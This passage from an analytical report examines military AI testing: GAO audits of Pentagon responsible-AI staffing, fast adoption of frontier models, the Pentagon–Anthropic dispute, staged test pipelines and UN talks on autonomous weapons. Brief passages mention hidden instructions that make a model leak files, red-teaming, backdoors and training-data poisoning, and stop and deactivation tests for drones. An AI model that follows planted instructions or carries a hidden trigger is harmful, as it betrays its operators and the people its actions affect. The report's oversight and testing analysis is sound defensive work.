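Even a full staff would be working under rules poorly suited to AI. GAO's audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) compared the Pentagon's test policies with practices at leading companies, which involve testers from the start, test in repeated cycles, ask users for feedback throughout, and use digital twins (virtual copies of a product).

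The policies for buying software and for urgent needs contained some of this, but those for major weapons and the middle tier, which together account for most weapons spending, contained very little. The services' own policies were generally no better.

GAO made 13 recommendations, of which the Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. GAO later said the Pentagon had rejected its recommendation that the Navy write agreements with end users into its test plans, so that testers get their feedback throughout. Leaving out these agreements is a serious omission for decision-support software, because nobody can measure automation bias without users, though it might be a minor one for a radio.

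The audit covered weapons in general, so it doesn't show how well anyone tests a particular AI system. But a learned model needs repeated testing more than most weapons do.

### Three people for 378 uses

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reports that the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026. The Responsible AI Division of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office aims to build trust in these systems through assessment, testing and monitoring. The Pentagon authorised ten posts for this work in 2023, but only three were filled in February 2026. The armed services and agencies do most of the work.

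Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's account of GAO's audit, adds that the council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. It still had no charter, and GAO warned that it could lapse again. Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April 2026. The Marine Corps told GAO that the responsible-AI tools weren't available on classified systems, and the Air Force complained that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models.

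GAO also surveyed officials from ten projects, which included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the answers:

- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles.
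- Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after it entered service.

The six projects are the least worrying, since a team that finds no risks probably hasn't looked carefully. The four are harder to judge because some were at an early stage and the principles come from a memo rather than a binding instruction. The three matter most, because a model can pass every test and still fail when the enemy changes its camouflage. Ten projects are too few to show how common the problem in the last group is. Even if GAO had picked them at random, three in ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

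The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. Similar problems go back years. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon couldn't fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce. GAO has also reported that the Pentagon was not set up to collect lessons from its AI purchases, such as which testing requirements to put in a contract.

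### Thirty days to adopt a new model

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for adopting frontier models, the most capable ones available, within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements that are not set by law. Four months later, the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI vendors approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

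Kane and Chaudhry report how long some of the necessary steps take:

| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Get a security clearance for a new engineer | Most of a year |
| Accredit a Pentagon computing facility | 6 to 18 months, or over two years for classified or complex systems |
| Certify a system as secure enough for a government network | 12 to 18 months |
| Adopt a new frontier model under the January strategy | 30 days |

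In a mid-2026 survey, no Pentagon decision-maker reported getting the network certification in under six months. The 30-day rule therefore can't work without waivers or a much faster kind of approval.

Thirty days could be enough for a test, though. In the earlier example, measuring a staff's error-catching rate to within five percentage points took about 7,400 recommendations. At five minutes each, that is about 617 hours of work, which four reviewers could finish in four weeks while other testers ran benchmarks and attacks. But the reviewers, the secret data and the computers would all have to be ready on the first day.

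Testers would also need to be ready for new models often. If eight vendors each released four models a year, a new one would arrive about every 11 days, and a team that spent 30 days on each would be testing two or three at any time. This estimate assumes that each model is tested for only one use. A model that summarises travel rules would need a different assessment from one that ranks targets.

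Kane and Chaudhry want the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, but they conclude that it has far less capacity than it needs to evaluate generative AI independently. They say it currently relies on vendors' own benchmarks, so it has no independent methods or results. It often can't use data from its own operations to train AI because its contracts didn't secure the rights.

### What Congress and the White House have ordered

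Congress tried to fill part of the gap through the fiscal 2026 defence act. It authorised a testing sandbox (a protected environment for trying out systems), an evaluation team drawn from different parts of the department, and a subcommittee to decide who is accountable for AI oversight. According to Kane and Chaudhry, none of the three existed in August 2026, and their deadlines had passed. The act also ordered a national security AI institute at a university, but the institute's mandate is to do research and training, not to provide a permanent testing service.

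In June the White House added its own orders in NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI. The Pentagon had to work through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in codes and electronic spying. White House officials review the methods before publication "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see some of them.

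The White House told officials to write a plan for computing resources within 90 days, and said the plan should include a test range if Congress provides the money. It also ordered a reserve of outside AI experts and more research on reliability and control.

These orders are sensible, but NSPM-11 names only the officials who must write the methods, not the office that must run the tests. Nguyen and Horowitz argue that a standard is "only as good as the means to verify it". Among those means they list independent evaluation, a test range, skilled people and computing power, which all cost more than writing down a method.

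The NSA might supply some of the remaining capacity, since it already has cleared staff and secure computers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the agency has a key role in the government's new model-testing programme, though its deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part. Because the programme is voluntary, the NSA has little authority to reject a company's model.

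### The Anthropic dispute

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was partly about who decides whether a model is fit for a particular use. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still banned using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and in February he gave Anthropic three days to accept.

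Anthropic said that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them yet. It said it had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve the systems' reliability, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

The Pentagon replied that the decision wasn't Anthropic's to make. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon had no interest in AI weapons that operate without human involvement and wanted only to use the model "for all lawful purposes", according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. Emil Michael, an under secretary, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting to personally control the military, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

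The two sides were closer on the near-term use of autonomous weapons than on who should make the final decision. Both had good arguments. A developer knows its model's weaknesses better than any customer does, and it would be irresponsible to sell a product for a job it can't do. But a company is unelected and doesn't know the mission, and a commander can't base plans on a tool whose supplier may object during a war.

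"Lawful" and "reliable" are also different standards, since a use can be legal and still be beyond what the model can do. Tests could have settled Anthropic's claim, at least for a stated weapon and environment and a maximum error rate agreed in advance. An independent body could have run them with secret data and told both sides the results. Neither side's public statements offered such results, so the argument was about trust instead.

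Anthropic refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed. The campaign against Iran, in which American forces used Claude through Maven, began on 28 February. In March, while the military was relying on the model in that war, Hegseth formally declared its use in the department's systems a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

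A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing among other things that the ruling conflicts with a California court's decision on a parallel designation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The litigation is about the Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier, so its outcome won't establish whether Claude is reliable enough for any weapon.

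NSPM-11 has since made the Pentagon's position a general rule, so no vendor may disable or materially change a fielded system without government approval. The rule also helps testers, because their results stay valid only while the model stays the same.

Requiring approval for material changes to a model can delay security fixes. Vendors often find flaws first because they have the most users. If a company discovers that a hidden instruction can make its model leak files, it cannot ship a material fix until the fix is approved. A six-month wait would leave the flaw in place all that time, but instant approval would mean nobody had checked the fix. The rule therefore works well only if the government can test a new version within days.

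Kane and Chaudhry also criticise the memorandum's order to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies. They think the order rewards vendors that set fewer limits, while the Pentagon can't verify what any of them deliver. They don't want companies making policy either, but a government that insists on being the only judge of a model needs the capacity to evaluate it.

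### Britain, NATO and China

In Britain, named Responsible AI Senior Officers oversee how their parts of the Ministry of Defence apply the rules in JSP 936. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is their progress report. These officers are harder to ignore than a council without a charter, but they still need testers. The number of cleared evaluators each officer can call on would show more about capacity than the existence of the post. Britain also has government laboratories with relevant skills, including the AI Security Institute, which took part in the experiments on poisoned training data.

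NATO's members own nearly all of the alliance's weapons and do most of the testing. NATO's 2024 AI strategy calls for a shared testing network, drawing on test centres linked to DIANA, the alliance's technology accelerator. Sharing would help small countries that can't afford their own ranges, but it would require allies to exchange secret test data and accept each other's results. Even the American services struggle with that. Kane and Chaudhry report that a service often repeats the whole security review when it is supposed to accept another's certification.

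NATO can buy AI quickly. In 2025 it acquired a version of Maven about six months after setting out what it needed. A test by one ally could spare the others a lot of work, but any fault it missed would be in all their systems.

China publishes nothing comparable to GAO's audits, so outsiders can't count its testers or its unfilled posts. Some of the best evidence comes from Chinese military experts. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Bresnick of the research centre CSET, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found experts worried about poor military data, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust the systems. The articles are several years old, and experts who want more money for testing have a reason to describe it as weak. Still, China has little combat data of its own to test on because it hasn't fought a major war since 1979, and that is hard to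 fix with money.

American testing failures are visible because American auditors publish them, so they don't prove that American testing is the worst of the four. China's secrecy isn't evidence that it is ahead, and the claim that the United States must skip tests to keep up with China rests partly on Chinese testing that outsiders can't see.

### The case for speed

Delays in approval kill people too. If a program that could warn soldiers of incoming drones spends a year waiting for a certificate, some soldiers will die that year because they didn't have it. Waiting still feels safe to officials, because people will blame them for a program that fails but not for those deaths.

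The existing system is also slow. GAO found in 2025 that 79 major American weapons programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from 10 years in 2019. An AI model would be obsolete long before then. Hegseth has openly acknowledged the trade-off: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

Some things can only be learned in use. No laboratory predicted every way that snow, wrecked tanks and camouflage would confuse image recognisers in Ukraine. A force that fields a rough version early finds out what breaks and what its soldiers need. GAO similarly recommends that the Pentagon test in repeated cycles with users. Slow reviews can make systems less safe, because the approved version may lack a year of fixes.

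Suppose a drone-warning program has an 80% chance of working, in which case it saves two soldiers a month. There is a 20% chance that it has a hidden flaw, such as drowning out good warnings with false ones, and then it costs three lives a month until somebody notices. A six-month test would certainly find the flaw. On average, waiting for the test costs

0.8 × 2 × 6 = 9.6 lives,

and fielding the program at once costs

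0.2 × 3 × m = 0.6m lives,

where m is the number of months before somebody notices the flaw. Fielding at once is better if that takes less than 16 months. With soldiers watching the program every day, it probably would.

The argument that use teaches is strong, but it holds only if somebody records what happened and can withdraw the system. Soldiers notice quickly when their own warnings fail, but they may never learn that a building recommended as a target was full of civilians, and a backdoor does nothing until the enemy chooses to use it. Three of the ten officials in GAO's survey didn't know whether anyone would be monitoring their systems.

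Testing is also not the main cause of those 12 years, and skipping it would deliver weapons sooner but leave their flaws in place. GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" because it often reveals that a programme's plans were unrealistic from the beginning.

### Untested systems in the hands of troops

Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushed testing defeats its own purpose. When nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and work around it. The military is left with an unused system that it has paid for and trained people on.

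There is some evidence for this. The analysts in Somalia stopped using an early version of Maven until somebody fixed its flickering boxes. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when researchers told them that the adviser had been extensively tested. But the cadets were responding to a description rather than to test results, so the experiment shows that a reputation for testing increases use, whether or not the system deserves it. A commander could get the same effect by announcing that a bad system had passed.

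The danger that troops will trust an untested system too much seems better supported. The Patriot crews kept using their system when its assumptions failed. American forces used Maven throughout the Iran campaign without any published figures for its accuracy there. People may be willing to use software that is fast, fluent and in demand even if it hasn't been tested.

Both errors come from not knowing how well the system performs in different conditions. An officer who knows that a recogniser finds 90% of tanks in summer and 50% in snow can rely on it in summer and double-check its results in snow. Without those figures, the officer has to guess, and will sometimes rely on it in snow.

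Pressure to field military AI is still growing. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and other unmanned systems to begin operating by October 2027. The near-term deadlines she describes cover guidance, careers, legal powers and the choice of a commander, but not testing.

### Testing as fast as the updates

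If the test in the drone-warning example takes one month instead of six, waiting loses 1.6 lives, and fielding at once is better only if somebody would notice the flaw within about 2.7 months. So a military that invests in fast testing has less reason to skip tests.

Most of the time can come out of the preparation. A standing team would keep hidden test data, cleared reviewers and approved computers ready, and put each new version through stages:

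1. The team runs the new version through the stored tests, which takes hours, and compares it with the version in service and with the one that officials originally approved.
2. A red team attacks it, including with hidden instructions, while reviewers work through an exercise with planted errors.
3. The new version runs beside the old one on live data, but nobody acts on its output.
4. A few units use it for a limited job, with the old version ready to take over.

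The third stage takes little staff time because reviewers can concentrate on the cases where the two versions disagree. Suppose the software makes 2,000 recommendations a day and the versions differ on 4% of them. One reviewer could check those 80 cases in about seven hours. If the new version is right in 400 of a week's 560 disagreements and the old one is right in the other 160, the new version gets 240 more of the week's 14,000 recommendations right, an improvement of 1.7 percentage points. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the cases where the versions agree, because both may be wrong.

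This works less well for agents. An agent's second step depends on the result of its first, so a version that isn't allowed to act never reaches the situations its own actions would have created. Testers would need to simulate those situations. No fast routine will prove that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a million uses, so weapons that act without a person's approval will still need fixed limits and slower trials.

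Kane and Chaudhry propose that the Pentagon give fast-changing models provisional security approval and then monitor them, because current reviews examine a version that is often out of date before the paperwork is finished. Models would still need a separate test of whether they do their job. Kane and Chaudhry suggest basing independent testing at universities and federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already does classified evaluations.

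The number of stages a model has to pass should depend on its job. A model that drafts leave forms could go into service after the first stage, well within 30 days, but one that ranks targets should go through all four even if that takes longer. The testers also need the power to switch a unit back to the old version without first asking the office that bought the new one.

The cost is modest by military standards. If an evaluator costs $300,000 a year including equipment, 100 of them would cost $30 million, a tenth of what Hegseth expected to save by cutting the test office. Hiring them would take longer than finding the money, because at the present pace several more generations of models would come out before an engineer recruited today got a security clearance.

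## International commitments and outside checks

A country's testers can examine its own military software but not another country's, even though one country's faulty drone may hit another's ship, and a false alarm on one side can start a war between them. Governments have responded mostly with promises, none of which lets one country check another's tests.

### Promises about testing and control

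In its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called on countries to get better at assessing AI, to try to ensure "human suspension at any time" of weapons, and to avoid the premature use of technologies that could do serious harm. In its 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ministry proposed a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels".

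But China listed no risk levels or tests, and the difficult cases fall between low and high risk. Software that recommends targets, for example, could count as low risk because a person decides, or as high risk because that person has little time to check the recommendation.

The United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023. More than 50 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The endorsers agreed that military AI should undergo "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" within well-defined uses and throughout its life, and that it should have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither this declaration nor China's text is legally binding. The American text is more specific about testing, since a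 well-defined use is close to an operating envelope, but China's provision for suspending a weapon "at any time" is stricter than the American safeguard.

The REAIM summits on responsible military AI have produced similar promises. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports that the REAIM commitment recommended risk assessments and robust testing before militaries adopt AI. About 60 countries backed the texts from the 2023 summit in The Hague and the 2024 summit in Seoul. But according to Reuters, only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit in Spain signed its declaration, and the United States and China did not.

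### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The most detailed negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The members could agree on little, as the history of the draft's wording on testing shows.

In December 2025 the experts provisionally agreed, in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), that states should test lethal autonomous weapons, including through "realistic simulations". States should also ensure that someone can deactivate the weapons in time "and/or" that they can destroy or disable themselves. A drone that destroys itself after an hour might therefore qualify even if nobody could deactivate it before then.

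By July 2026 the draft was stricter. It called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and for targeting functions that are "adequately predictable and reliable". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, welcomed the draft in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia weakened the text that the group adopted on 4 September, and that it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted" at the last minute, according to a transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In NSPM-11, the United States requires its own systems to be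 reliable, so it presumably objected to an international commitment rather than to reliability itself.

Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the group had repeatedly considered requiring weapons to be "adequately predictable" but failed to agree. The group's chair said the final text still requires that people can understand a weapon's likely effects in different circumstances. Understanding those effects is hard without testing, but the text does not specify an agreed property for testers to measure.

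In November, the treaty's members gave the experts until the end of 2028 to write an agreement and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. By one campaign's count, 98 states supported or were open to a binding agreement. But the members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a deal, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out.

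### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, already requires many states to review new weapons. A member that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". China, Russia and Britain are members. The United States is not, but Pentagon rules require legal reviews.

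A lawyer doing this review needs to know what the weapon actually hits, because the law forbids weapons that soldiers can't direct at a specific military target. A design document isn't enough to establish that. For an ordinary bomb, the lawyer mostly needs to know how far from the aiming point it lands, but for a weapon that picks its own targets, the lawyer also needs to know how often it picks the wrong ones.

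Suppose a drone that hunts tanks also attacks one in 1,000 civilian vehicles it sees. In a desert where it sees 20 civilian lorries on each mission, it would attack one about once in 50 missions. Near a town where it sees 10,000 civilian vehicles on each mission, it would attack about ten every time. A lawyer could reasonably allow the first use and prohibit the second, but only if testers have measured the error rate and somebody has estimated the traffic.

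Updates make these reviews harder. Under the December 2025 draft, states should review changes that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon finds and attacks targets. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted to delete "significant" because states could read it too permissively. With learned software, nobody knows whether a change is significant until someone has tested it. Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026), in *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, propose continuous legal review of materially modified systems, along with stronger technical standards. In practice, the lawyer could set maximum error rates in the first review. Testers would then check every update and send it back to the lawyer if it exceeded those rates.

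It is also unclear what counts as the weapon. The experts' definition covers any "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without its operator intervening. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari points out that in a network of sensors, software and weapons, the combination may change from one attack to the next. A sensor might then need a legal review merely because it could supply data for an autonomous strike. Including such parts would help catch errors that begin outside the weapon, but it would add a lot of testing, since ten sensors, five programs and four weapons can form 200 chains with one of each.

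### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him at greater length, including his statement that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

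The first rule would cover every armed drone, while the second might exempt an air-defence battery that shoots down a single rocket. Being "involved" could also mean anything from choosing each target to pressing a button once a day.

China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*), a phrase that is broader but no clearer. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement on military decisions. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The understanding may still influence officials who want to keep people involved, but without a text, either country would find it hard to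 show that the other had broken it.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics think rivals can agree on such phrases only because each means something different by them. Their best evidence is China's definition of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon, from a 2022 working paper. *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, lists the definition's five features. A weapon apparently must have all five to count as unacceptable, so a developer could avoid the label by removing any one.

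| Feature | A change that would remove it |
|---|---|
| It carries enough force to kill | Use a payload that only damages equipment |
| No human intervenes during the entire mission | Have an operator approve one step |
| Nobody can stop it once it is active | Add a stop command |
| It kills regardless of conditions and targets | Give it a list of permitted targets |
| It learns and expands its functions beyond human prediction | Freeze the model before launch |

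Few commanders would want a weapon with all five features, because it might attack their own troops. A ban on such weapons would therefore require China to give up almost nothing. China said the definition was not limited to these features, but adding more would narrow the category further if a weapon had to have them all.

China sets a much stricter standard for "acceptable" weapons, which must always remain under human control and allow people to intervene at any time. A drone that attacks only tanks, doesn't learn in flight and can't be recalled would fit neither category. It isn't "unacceptable", because it isn't indiscriminate and doesn't evolve, but it isn't "acceptable" either, because nobody can intervene. China could therefore defend the drone if its own forces flew it and condemn it if American forces did. Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military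 use of AI* calls China's approach a form of "strategic ambiguity" that helps it legitimise its own autonomous weapons while seeking limits on more advanced American ones.

Other countries also avoid committing to a fixed standard of human control. The American directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" can allow a weapon to choose its targets after launch. The same weapon would not meet the Tsinghua glossary's definition of "meaningful human control", which requires people to confirm the target and approve the strike. Russia told the treaty's members in September that the forms of control "should be left up to states to decide", according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye said that references to control created no new legal standards and did not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript from the same month.

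The sceptics are right that this is not yet an agreement about weapons. Negotiators could quickly find out where governments differ by defining tests for the terms they use. For example, they could ask each government whether a drone must obey a stop command within ten seconds, and what it must do when jamming blocks the command. If governments refused to answer, that would at least show how little they had agreed to.

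### What an outsider could check

Inspectors can check compliance with some arms treaties by counting weapons. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet medium-range missiles, inspectors from each side watched the other destroy its missiles. Autonomy is much harder to inspect, because whether a drone waits for an operator's approval can depend on a software setting, which an army could change minutes after the inspectors left.

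Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the software, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. On their next visit, they could check whether the file was the same without learning how the software works. But they would still have to make sure that the drones run that file. A military that retrains its models every month would also have an innocent reason for the fingerprint to change every time.

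Test results would be more informative but more dangerous to share. If a country revealed that its recogniser does badly in snow, its enemy would know when to attack. Letting foreign inspectors run their own pictures through the recogniser would be riskier still, since they could use the results to design better camouflage. Türkiye said that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data, and other governments with weapons to protect will probably take the same view.

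In a war, an enemy can check some things about a military AI system without permission. It can jam a drone and watch whether the drone turns back, or take apart one that crashes. By then it is too late to prevent the war, and examining one drone doesn't show what software the others run.

### Partial measures

Governments could share their test methods without sharing the results. Two rivals might agree that every armed drone must pass 299 stop tests in a row, some of them under jamming, before entering service. Each would want the other to do this out of self-interest, because the other's runaway drone could hit its forces. Neither could verify that the other had run the tests, and a very detailed method might reveal which kinds of jamming a military fears. Stop tests would be a good place to start because they reveal less than recognition tests.

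A channel for reporting incidents would help after something went wrong. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the United States had announced such a channel after a summit in September. But a government that attacked on purpose would also use the channel to say the attack was an accident.

Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that a drone strike on their ship was accidental. If the other side would call 90% of the time after an accident and 60% of the time after a deliberate attack, a call raises the probability of an accident only to 60%. If the other side would ground all its drones of that type for a week 60% of the time after an accident but only 10% of the time after an attack, the grounding alone raises the probability to 86%. The channel for such calls should therefore come with agreed actions that the other side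 can see and that would put an attacker at a disadvantage. The two militaries should also practise using the channel, since a call that takes three hours to reach the right officer may come too late.

Joint exercises on safety procedures need not involve secret software. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the UN's disarmament research institute held four workshops on invented battlefield scenarios, open to all delegates, during the UN talks in August and September 2026. Those workshops were about law, but navies could use the same format to agree on what a crew should do when an uncrewed boat approaches and doesn't answer the radio, and on a signal that the boat has lost contact with its operator. Such exercises would test people and procedures rather than the boat's software, but a crew that recognises a malfunction is less likely to return fire.

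States could also publish how they review weapons. The December 2025 draft encouraged a voluntary exchange of review practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. A useful description would state who conducts the review, what test evidence they must see and which changes require a new review. Publication doesn't prove that anyone follows the process, as the Nimrod case showed. But it lets a country's own lawmakers, auditors and reporters compare the stated process with what happened, and they can often find out more than a foreign inspector could. This works less well in China, which publishes no audits like GAO's.
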